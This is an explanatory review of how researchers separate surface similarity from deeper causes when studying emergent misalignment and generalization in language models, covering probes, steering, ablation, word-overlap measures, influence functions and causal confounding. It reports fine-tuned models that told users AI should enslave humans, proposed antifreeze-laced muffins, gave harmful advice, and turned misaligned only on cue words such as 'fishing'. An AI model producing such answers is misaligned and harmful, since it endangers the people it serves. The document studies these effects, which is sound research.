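# Separating surface similarity from deeper causes in studies of how language models generalize

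## Transfer claims and the rival explanation from surface similarity

In machine learning, generalization is how a model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on an enormous amount of it. Nobody can yet predict from theory how further training on one kind of text will change a model's output on another, so researchers find out by experiment. For example, they train a model on computer code, then ask it about something else and compare its answers with those it gave before. A change in behaviour on inputs unlike the training inputs is called *transfer*.

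Transfer can be explained in two rival ways. The first is by a *deep cause*, a property of the content or of the model's internal state that produces the change whatever the wording or format. Candidates include harmful intent in the training examples and a persona, a character whose manner the model's text takes on. The second is by *surface features*, properties that a simple program could read off without understanding the text, such as its words, length, layout or answer format. If the test prompts look like the training prompts, the model may only be producing what it learned to produce for inputs that look like that. The difference matters in practice because a developer who blames a persona will watch for the persona and may miss a fault that only a certain layout brings out.

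### Fine-tuning, activations and directions

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a much smaller dataset, usually for a specific purpose. A bank might fine-tune a general chatbot on a few thousand of its own letters to customers, so that the chatbot writes in the bank's style.

Inside the model, text passes through a stack of layers. After each layer every token (a word or a piece of one) has a long list of numbers attached to it, and these numbers are the model's *activations*. The token "king" has one such list, "queen" another. A list of numbers is also a point in a space of many dimensions, which means that researchers can subtract activations, average them and measure the angles between them. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace much of the appeal of this geometry to an old result about word vectors: the step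 from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman". A step of this kind is a *direction*, a vector taken to stand for a concept. For whole texts the usual recipe is a difference of two averages,

$$v = \bar{h}_{A} - \bar{h}_{B},$$

where $\bar{h}_A$ is the mean activation over texts that have the property (harmful answers, for instance) and $\bar{h}_B$ the mean over texts that lack it.

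A *linear probe* is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and predicts a label from the total. In a well-known case recounted by Lee and colleagues, researchers used probes on the activations of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. They first tried to tell black stones from white, and the probes were only 62–75% accurate. Probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" were 99% accurate, which showed that the activations already contained the information.

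Probes only read activations, so to change something, researchers intervene while the model is running. *Steering* adds a direction $v$ to the activations $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. When researchers turned up a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, its answers drifted towards the bridge. *Ablation* removes a direction, giving $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$, where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length one. In an experiment in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), ablating a single positive–negative direction removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at judging film reviews. If guessing scores 50%, a loss of that size would lower a model's score from 90% to just under 60%.

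### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues set off most of the recent work with a transfer claim in *Emergent Misalignment*, first posted in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 examples, each pairing a routine programming request, such as one for a function that copies a file, with code that contained a security hole. None of the examples labelled the code as unsafe or dealt with how AI should treat people.

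Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the discovery was an accident. The team was studying whether models can describe their own tendencies, and the fine-tuned model rated its alignment at 40 out of 100. The model refused a request for a napalm recipe. The researchers then tried innocuous prompts: what is your wish, what should I do when I am bored, I've had enough of my husband. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and one proposed muffins laced with antifreeze.

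Betley and colleagues used the name *emergent misalignment* for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, 20% of its answers to a selection of eight questions were clearly misaligned, as were 5.9% of its answers to a larger set of 48. GPT-4o without the insecure code almost never gave such answers, and most of the other datasets they trained on as controls did not produce the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team picked the eight questions after the fact, for showing interesting behaviour, but registered the set of 48 in advance. About 6% is therefore the fairer measure of how broad the effect was.

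Others have since reproduced the result, which shows that the effect is real, but fine-tuning does not always produce it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced it by training on insecure code and on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment scores fell after insecure-code training in all four model families tested. Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the twelve open models they tested showed it in both training runs, and both of those models had more than 200 billion parameters.

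### Three claims in one sentence

A typical summary of such work is that training on insecure code activates a misaligned persona, which makes the model misbehave everywhere. This summary combines three claims: the behaviour transfers, the training and test inputs share an internal representation, and that shared representation causes the transfer. The term *representation-driven transfer* is accurate only when all three hold, and each claim needs its own evidence.

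A before-and-after comparison is too weak to support the claim about behaviour, because almost any fine-tuning can make a model behave slightly worse. Schreiber and Goldstein train a second copy of the model on secure code with the same settings, and count only the difference between the two copies as emergent misalignment. The claim also requires several training runs, and questions that the researchers chose before seeing any answers. The word "unlike" in the definition of transfer is harder to make precise. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, one fifth of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. When a user reported being bored on a road trip, the model gave no misaligned answers, but when the user was on a *fishing* trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The model also answered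 "How do I make a quick buck?" safely, but when the researchers added "in the maritime industry", 4.3% of answers were misaligned. The behaviour transferred here from recipes to boredom and money, but only to prompts that carried a cue from the harmful part of the training data. These pairs of prompts cannot establish whether the cue works as a word or as a topic.

Testing the claim of a shared representation requires measuring the model's activations on both training and test inputs. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked its 2.1 million directions by how much each one's activation increased on the test questions after fine-tuning. One direction, which they labelled a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. This is good evidence that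 differently trained models have something in common. But the ranking used only test questions, so it doesn't show that the training inputs activate the same direction.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability, a distinction that applies equally well to chatbots. A signal is weakly decodable if a probe can extract it from inputs like those the probe was trained on. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still works after someone deliberately alters the inputs, for example by replacing an instruction about a red mug with one about a blue bowl. A probe that relied only on the words "red mug" would pass the weak test and fail the strong one.

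Even if a probe passes both tests, that doesn't show whether the model uses the signal, which is what the causal claim is about. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, could predict whether a tweet was positive or negative from a handful of emotion directions with about 90% accuracy. When they removed those directions from the running model, its own accuracy on tweets fell by only 1 to 2.5 percentage points more than after a random removal of matched size. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a probe for truthfulness into components and ablated them in groups of equal size. Ablating components that carried weight in the probe, but to which the model's answers were not especially sensitive, flipped 6% of true-or-false answers. Ablating components that mattered to both the probe and the answers flipped between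 13% and 27%, while ablating random components flipped 1%.

The causal claim therefore needs interventions, preferably in both directions. Steering the original model along a direction tests whether that direction is enough to produce the behaviour, and removing it from the fine-tuned model tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did versions of both. Pushing GPT-4o along the toxic-persona direction caused misalignment, and pushing the misaligned models the opposite way suppressed it. As a control, a change of the same size elsewhere in the model should have much less effect, and this comparison can considerably alter how a result is interpreted. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) took models fine-tuned on harmful advice and replaced the output of five attention heads, components that move information between tokens,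 with the output of the same heads in the original model. In the model trained on risky financial advice, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%, while replacing random heads left the rate at 55.3%. In the model trained on bad medical advice, they fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, but replacing random heads already lowered the rate to 33.5%. Compared with the random control, the effect is large in the financial model and modest in the medical one, and both results rest on nine prompts.

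Interventions of this sort can show that a direction drives the output, but not which property of the prompt activated it. Haseeb and Tahir computed their direction by subtracting average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers, and they warn that it may also encode differences in content or style. A direction labeled "misalignment" could therefore partly represent a kind of text in which the model has learned to give bad answers.

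### What surface similarity would predict

Someone could fine-tune a model to give helpful, detailed answers to the invented prompt "What is the fastest way to knock out a guard?" and many others like it. We can then compare two test prompts with that one.

- "What is the fastest way to knock out a wall?" has nine of its ten words in common with the training prompt, in the same order and the same layout. The intent is home renovation.
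- "Need our night watchman unconscious before nine. Suggestions?" has no word in common with it, and a different layout. The intent is the same assault.

If the effect of training depends on harmful intent, the model's behaviour should change on the watchman prompt but not on the wall prompt. If it depends on surface similarity, the reverse should happen. Most real test sets instead contain harmful requests that resemble the harmful training requests in intent, wording and layout, so the two explanations predict the same result.

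Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious from harmless prompts and got more than 98% right on fresh examples from the same datasets. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the malicious prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts correctly and flagged the rest as malicious. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless requests to break the pattern, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had learned to detect phrasing much more than harm. This undermines evidence for shared representations that relies on probe accuracy. It does not show that the models' own behaviour depends on phrasing, since a model may distinguish a bomb from bread while a probe on its activations picks up something easier.

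Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports a contrasting result. Researchers varied the dose of Tylenol that a user claimed to have taken, changing only the number in the message. As the dose became dangerous, the direction for "afraid" grew more active and the direction for "calm" grew less active. A bigger number is itself a visible change, but a very small one, and a response that rises with the danger is hard to attribute to layout or vocabulary.

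Surface similarity explains some emergent misalignment results better than others. A crude version of the explanation fails on the original result, because a request for Python code and the question "What is your wish?" have almost no surface features in common. It is more plausible for the datasets of bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Quanta Magazine reports that models fine-tuned on these gave malicious answers about 40% of the time, compared with 5.9% for insecure code. This gap may reflect surface similarity rather than a closer link between bad advice and misalignment, since the training examples in those sets are people asking for advice, and so are many of the test questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the closer a test prompt was to the training data in the original model's activations, the more harmful the answers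 were after fine-tuning (an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness). They also found that recasting advice data as code, with the content unchanged, weakened the effect. Closeness in activation space reflects both meaning and form, so the correlation alone does not decide between the explanations. The cause of emergent misalignment remains in dispute.

### Exposure, outcome and confounder

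Epidemiologists often cannot run the experiment they would like, and they have terms for this problem. They call the suspected cause the *exposure* and the result the *outcome*. A *confounder* is a common cause of both, which makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls this a "spurious association". For example, smoking is a strong risk factor for pancreatic cancer, and in the large British cohort of *Coffee and pancreatic cancer risk among never‐smokers*, 26% of the women who drank five or more cups of coffee a day were smokers, compared with 11% of those who drank none. Among women who had never smoked, the study found little or no link between coffee and the cancer.

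In a transfer study, the exposure might be the activity of a supposed misalignment direction, and the outcome a harmful answer. The prompt's layout is a possible confounder because it could independently raise both the direction's activity and the chance of a harmful answer. Comparing only prompts with the same layout controls for this, just as studying only people who never smoked controls for smoking. Other methods can help when such a comparison is impossible or when nobody has measured the confounder.

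A *negative-control exposure* is a stand-in exposure that cannot cause the outcome but is open to the same biases as the real one. Similarly, a *negative-control outcome* is a stand-in outcome that the exposure cannot cause. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* explains that an association in either case can indicate leftover confounding. A *falsification test* is an analysis, fixed in advance, that must find no effect if the study's assumptions hold. The *E-value*, which *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* credits to VanderWeele and Ding, is a risk ratio (the rate of an outcome in one group divided by its rate in another). It shows how strong an unmeasured confounder must be to produce a whole result by itself, if its link to the exposure is as strong as its link to the outcome.

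## Measuring surface similarity

To compare only prompts with the same surface form, researchers need a way to measure how similar two texts are. Measures range from simple counts of shared words to distances between a model's activations. The further a measure gets from counting words, the harder it is to be sure that it captures only surface similarity.

### Words, length and answer format

The simplest measure is *Jaccard overlap*. It is the number of different words that two texts share, divided by the number of different words that occur in either:

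$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The prompt "What is the fastest way to knock out a guard?" and its counterpart that ends in "wall" share nine words. Together they contain eleven distinct words, so their overlap is 9/11, or about 0.82. The night-watchman prompt shares no words with the guard prompt, so their overlap is 0.

Jaccard overlap also ignores word order. "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge" contain the same six words, so both have an overlap of 4/6 with "The actor paid the judge", although only the first implies it. Counting pairs of adjacent words doesn't help here, because both sentences then score 2/8.

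Even a measure this crude can expose a weak benchmark. *SEA-NLI* (2026) tests cultural knowledge about Southeast Asia by asking a model whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. As a check, its creators wrote a rule that guessed the answer from Jaccard overlap alone. The rule's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 57% on the unfiltered examples. After filtering, it was 54% on the normal version of the test and 40% on the hard version.

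Jaccard overlap gives "the" as much weight as "guard". BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents against a query, gives rare words more weight. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, use a version that scores a document $d$ for a query $q$ as

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w} n_q(w)\cdot \text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{n_d(w)}{n_d(w)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\bar D}\right)}$$

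The sum runs over every word $w$ in the vocabulary. Its terms work as follows.

- $n_q(w)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the query, so words outside the query contribute nothing.
- $n_d(w)$ is the number of times it occurs in the document. The fraction is 0 if the document lacks the word, and repetition pushes it towards 1 with diminishing returns. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and a document of average length, one occurrence gives 0.45, two give 0.63 and ten give 0.89.
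- $k_1$ sets how quickly those returns diminish.
- $|d|/\bar D$ is the document's length relative to the average, and $b$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a long document loses for its length.
- $\text{IDF}(w)$, the inverse document frequency, is the weight for rarity:

$$\text{IDF}(w)=\log\left(1+\frac{N-N_w+0.5}{N_w+0.5}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents and $N_w$ is the number that contain the word. In a set of 6,000 training prompts, a word that occurs in 5,000 would have a weight of 0.18, and one that occurs in five would have a weight of 7. Most of the words that the wall and guard prompts share would then count for very little, though "knock" would still count.

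Length is even easier to measure, but its effect is hard to separate from that of word overlap. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) measured overlap by Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character edits that turn one text into another. Models did worse on sentence pairs with less overlap and on longer sentences, so either feature could be responsible. Answer format (multiple choice, code template, free-form question) has no natural scale, so researchers can only label each prompt and compare prompts with the same label.

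### The HANS test

Word overlap has previously misled researchers about what a model had learned. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis. The standard training set, MNLI, contained some examples whose hypothesis used only words from the premise. The hypothesis followed in 2,158 of these and did not in only 261, so a model could do well by answering "yes" whenever the words matched. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs with matching words, and in half of them the hypothesis does not follow. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, then the state of the art, were almost always right on the half where the shortcut works. On the other half, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, while guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped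 subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", even though earlier tests of grammar suggested that it could tell subjects from objects. Adding 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%, mostly fixed the problem. BERT apparently had the information it needed, but MNLI contained few examples that required using it.

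Larger models did not reliably avoid the shortcut. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) describes an experiment where RoBERTa and the far larger GPT-3, both fine-tuned on MNLI, did about equally well on HANS. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), a model with 530 billion parameters scored 52% on HANS with no worked examples in the prompt and 73% with several. Small models still struggle. Gemma 3 1B scored 52% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT was right on only 9.5% of the cases where the words match but the hypothesis does not follow. A training method that discounts shortcuts raised this to 54%, though results varied widely between runs. The training method in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026)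 also raised the HANS scores of LLaMA and Qwen models, mainly on the pairs where the shortcut fails.

The evidence for newer models is less direct. *MGAL* (2026) tested models on filling in a missing sentence, and they often chose one that repeated years and names from the surrounding text but did not fit the argument. The paper used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to work out why the models had failed. This is weaker evidence than HANS provides, because a model that relies on matching words is bound to get half of the HANS examples wrong.

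### Embeddings and activations

A *sentence embedding* is a single vector for a whole text, usually from a separate model trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An ideal embedding would place the watchman prompt nearer to the guard prompt than the wall prompt is.

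Real embeddings also depend a good deal on wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of shared words and shared meaning on models' internal representations. Shared words influenced the representations throughout the models' depth, even in models trained specifically for similarity of meaning. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve ways of scoring how relevant a training example is to a given text. It tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two examples another method would rank higher. When the two methods were of different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only if one measured word overlap and the other used embeddings. Guessing would score 50%. Some agreement is to be expected, because texts on the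 same subject tend to use the same words, but it makes high embedding similarity poor evidence of shared meaning alone.

Activation distance uses the model under study instead of a separate one. Researchers often take the activations at the last token of the prompt, since the model starts its answer from there. They can then measure either the angle or the straight-line distance between two activations, and this choice can reverse a result. In one Gemma model, Li and colleagues found that activations for different prompts pointed in almost the same direction (cosines between 0.95 and 0.99) but varied widely in size, so straight-line distance mostly reflected differences in size. By that measure, prompts further from the training data appeared to get more harmful answers, while the cosine measure gave the opposite result.

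### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues tested whether prompts closer to the training data get more harmful answers. They sampled 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and kept the 822 that a small model answered harmfully when told to be evil. This filter removed prompts that leave no room for harm. They then fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, in twelve combinations of model and dataset.

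For each combination they averaged the activations $h(x_i)$ of the $n$ training prompts, using the model as it was before fine-tuning. The distance of a test prompt $x$ from this centre $\mu$ was

$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\mu\big),\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(x_i)$$

After the models were fine-tuned, GPT-5.4 rated the harmfulness of each of their answers from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of at most 20, and correlated distance with the average harmfulness of each bin. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation averaged −0.73 across the twelve settings, against −0.07 for the same models without the harmful fine-tuning, so the pattern can't be explained just by prompts near the training data attracting harmful answers from any model. It also held without the filter, averaging −0.745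 over all 2,000 prompts in four models trained on insecure code.

A correlation of −0.73 between averages does not mean that distance predicts single answers equally well, because averaging removes most of the noise. Suppose that harmfulness follows a straight-line trend and that the noise is independent from prompt to prompt. A linear correlation of $r$ between single prompts then becomes, for averages of 20,

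$$r_{20}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r^2)/20}}$$

By this formula, a correlation of only −0.23 across single prompts is enough to produce one of −0.73 across bins. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about individual questions. Using activations recorded before fine-tuning, the researchers predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in alignment scores across questions. Their statistical model had 150 inputs, whereas distance is a single number, so the result shows that the activations contain information about alignment scores but not that distance captures it.

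Li and colleagues also report the layer with the strongest correlation for each model. Picking the best of dozens of layers inflates a result, but probably not by much here, since the correlation was clearly negative across many layers. The harmfulness ratings, which came from GPT-5.4, are a smaller worry. They had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human ratings of 200 answers, but random rating errors would weaken the correlation with distance, not create it.

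A more serious problem is that distance may be a proxy for the type of request. The researchers had GPT-5.4 rate how open-ended each prompt was, from exact instructions such as "Output yes or no" to requests for advice or a poem. More open-ended prompts were closer to the three advice datasets, and they also leave a model more room to say something harmful. Open-endedness did not correlate strongly with distance to the insecure code dataset, so it alone cannot explain the result there. But insecure code accounts for only four of the twelve settings, and the check covers only one surface feature. Others, such as whether a prompt contains code, could also matter. This finding led the team to test the same suspicion more directly by converting training data into other formats.

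### When only the wording changes

Li and colleagues then reworded the eight original emergent-misalignment questions without changing their meaning, either by appending random tokens or by paraphrasing. The random tokens greatly changed the models' behaviour. In the four models tested, the harmfulness of answers to different versions of the same question varied by an average of 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. A cause that operated regardless of wording would not produce such large differences.

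Distance from the training data barely predicted these swings. A misalignment direction computed the usual way, as a difference of averages, did not predict them reliably either. The researchers therefore used regression to find the direction along which the original model's activations best predicted the fine-tuned model's harmfulness on the 822 prompts. This direction predicted harmfulness moderately well on the altered questions. The table gives rank correlations with harmfulness. If distance were a good predictor, its correlation would be strongly negative.

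| Model and training data | Change to the prompt | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Random tokens | −0.06 | +0.34 | +0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | +0.24 | +0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.33 |
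| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.12 | +0.69 | +0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.33 |

Near-identical activations across versions of a question are unlikely to explain why distance failed, since the random tokens alone reproduced between 31% and 64% of the variance in activations. Li and colleagues suggest that distance works only when prompts differ in meaning, which would count against a purely surface explanation of the −0.73. The test cannot show that they are right, because neither random tokens nor a paraphrase turns a request for advice into a code template. The type of request, the surface feature most likely to matter, therefore stayed the same throughout.

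The fitted direction does not settle the question either, because regression finds whatever combination of form and meaning best predicts harmfulness. Fitting the direction also requires the fine-tuned model's answers, so unlike distance, it cannot be used to predict harmfulness before fine-tuning.

### Why distance cannot identify the cause

Activations encode format as well as meaning, and a distance adds the two together. Suppose, as a simplification, that every activation is the sum of a part $f$ that depends only on form and a part $m$ that depends only on meaning, at right angles to each other. The squared straight-line distance from the centre of the training data is then

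$$\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2=\lVert f-\mu_f\rVert^2+\lVert m-\mu_m\rVert^2$$

and the measurement gives only the total. A question about whether to take out a loan is close to the bad financial advice in meaning, because it is about money, and in form, because it is a person asking what to do. If the fine-tuned model answers it harmfully, either kind of closeness could be the reason. Real activations are unlikely to split so neatly, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

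More detailed geometric measures have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues found the 128 main directions in which the activations of training prompts vary, and measured how much of each test prompt's activation lay along them. During fine-tuning, the activations of test prompts with more overlap changed in ways more similar to those of the training prompts. At the best layer, overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% for random directions. At the last layer, overlap explained only 26%. In a conference abstract for *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, the team adds that overlap could also explain the alignment scores of individual questions. The random directions are a good control for the possibility that any 128 directions would work as well, but they cannot show what the training directions represent. One of those directions could encode "person asking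 for advice" as easily as "medicine".

To help check whether activation distance reflects more than surface similarity, a researcher could put it into a regression with Jaccard overlap, BM25, length and answer format. If distance then added no predictive power, there would be no need for an explanation beyond the measured surface features. If distance still predicted harm, the remaining association could reflect meaning or an unmeasured surface feature. This kind of statistical adjustment cannot replace prompts in which form and meaning lead to different predictions, as they do in HANS.

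### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

Training-data attribution approaches the problem from the other end, by looking for the individual training examples responsible for an output. If they turn out to be the ones that share its words, the surface explanation gains support. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that for every example. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. In a common form, the influence of a training example $z$ on an output $z'$ is

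$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

where $L$ is the model's error on a text, and the gradient $\nabla L$ is the list of how that error changes with each of the model's weights. The matrix $H$ describes how the training error curves, and researchers can only approximate it for a large model. Roughly speaking, an example scores highly if training on it would also reduce the error on $z'$. BM25 is a natural baseline because it uses no information from the model.

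Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a controlled comparison. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and kept only the test items that the model got right with those sentences and wrong without them. For these items they knew which sentences ought to come out on top. The results depended heavily on the pattern:

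- For reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself"), all of BM25's top ten sentences contained the pattern, compared with at most 30% for influence functions. The right and wrong versions differ in a single word, so word matching is ideal for the task.
- For word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?", BM25 and the best influence method did about equally well.
- For sentences such as "There are few cars" and for words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative, influence functions won. They reached up to 86% and 51% respectively.
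- For facts, influence functions also beat BM25, but reached only 35% at best. The scoring put BM25 at a disadvantage here, since it compared a true statement with a false one that differed only in the answer, and BM25 did much better when it ranked sentences against the true statement alone.

Sindlinger and colleagues also describe studies from 2022 and 2025 in which BM25 beat attribution methods at finding the texts that support a fact. Influence functions thus have an advantage only for some kinds of behaviour.

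The two methods also select mostly different texts. Anders and colleagues ranked 100,000 training documents for each of 100 prompts, and in the model OLMo2-1B the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. When the researchers used a cruder influence estimate that left out $H$, the overlap fell to 1%. The better estimate agreed more with word matching, which suggests that shared wording is part of how training examples affect a model, but comparing rankings cannot show which list is right. On fine-tuning data, Schoenegger and Roth found that BM25 often matched examples because they repeated the same instructions or prompt template, while gradient and embedding methods more often grouped examples with similar structure or similar kinds of answer. They inspected only 60 pairs of results by hand, but the finding suggests that BM25 can measure prompt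 format when a researcher means to measure topic.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used attribution to estimate how much each training example contributed to emergent misalignment, then checked the estimates by retraining. A model fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The examples differ in their effect, although all of them are bad advice. Neither an example's length nor the model's error on it predicted its effect well.

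Which examples mattered also depended on the model. Influence scores from different models were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas scores from different training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. The wording of the training data is the same for every model, so a fixed measure of word overlap could not explain why the scores differ between models, though models may well respond to different surface features. However, the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more often to safety questions, many of which ask for advice as the training examples do, than to questions about the model's worldview. Paulo and colleagues compared influence scores with a harmfulness classifier, which was worse at identifying the examples that mattered, but they did not compare them with BM25. It is therefore still unclear whether the most damaging examples are the ones worded most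 like the test questions.

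## The causal role of prompt format

Prompt format could be an alternative explanation for many transfer results, but it is a confounder in only some of these studies, because a confounder must influence both the exposure and the outcome. If the exposure is the choice of fine-tuning data, for example, the layout of a later test prompt cannot have influenced that choice.

Prompt format can be a confounder, one part of a bundled treatment, a mediator or a trigger. Causal diagrams, which draw an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects, help to distinguish these roles. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024), a tutorial for the human sciences, uses them to work out when data can reveal a causal effect. *Adjusting* for a variable means comparing only cases that have the same value of it, or approximating that comparison with a regression. Adjusting for format is the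 obvious remedy only when format is a confounder.

### Format as a confounder

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect harmful intent on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, where 90% of the harmful prompts are free-form questions and 90% of the harmless ones are multiple choice. In the diagram, one arrow runs from format to the model's activations, because format affects what the model computes. Another runs from format to the label, because whoever assembled the data took most of the harmful prompts from free-form sources. A probe that detects only format will then be right 90% of the time, even if intent has no effect on the activations.

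Here the researcher should adjust for format, and can do so by testing the probe on free-form prompts alone, then on multiple-choice prompts alone. A probe that relies on layout will label every free-form prompt harmful, while a probe that detects intent will still separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The comparison is fair only if the harmful and harmless prompts within each format are also alike in other respects that affect the activations, such as length and vocabulary. Bulbulia calls this condition *conditional exchangeability*.

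### Positivity

Comparing within a format also requires that the format contain both harmful and harmless prompts. Epidemiologists call this requirement *positivity*. For prompts, it means that every format must occur with every label:

$$P(\text{label}=a \mid \text{format}=f)>0\quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } f$$

*Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* (2026) gives an everyday example of positivity. Among people with similar histories, some must attend services and some must not, or the estimate has to extrapolate beyond the data. Positivity is the only one of the three standard assumptions of causal inference that researchers can check directly. With prompts, they can count the prompts with each label in each format and look for zeros.

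A little algebra shows what goes wrong when there are zeros. Let $A$ be 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, let $F$ be 1 for free-form and 0 for multiple choice, and let some measurement $y$ depend on both:

$$y=\beta_A A+\beta_F F$$

If every harmful prompt is free-form and every harmless one is multiple choice, then $F=A$ and

$$y=(\beta_A+\beta_F)A$$

The data determine only the sum of the effects of intent and format. If the sum is 10, intent could account for all of it, or format could, and regression cannot distinguish these cases. A few exceptions make the two effects separable in principle, but the estimates are imprecise. If 1% of the prompts break the pattern, in equal numbers each way, the correlation between label and format is 0.98. The variance of each estimate is then $1/(1-0.98^2)\approx 25$ times as large as with no correlation, so the standard error is about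 five times as large.

Some combinations of format and label are missing by chance, and others are impossible. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) gives the example of a hysterectomy for someone born without a uterus, where there is no effect to estimate. Similarly, a recipe that contains no code can't have a software security hole. A harmful request in multiple-choice form, by contrast, may be missing only because nobody has written one. Researchers can then write the missing prompts, as in a two-by-two design for studying whether models recognise tests, or restrict the analysis and its conclusion to formats that have both labels.

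### The reasoning-mode study

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model Qwen3-14B has separate internal representations for three modes of reasoning: deduction (applying rules), induction (generalizing from examples) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). They took 250 problems for each mode, drawing all the deductive problems from the benchmark LogiQA 2.0, the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge and the abductive ones from αNLI. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the mode with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark necessarily scored 100% too, because the mode and source labels divide the problems identically.

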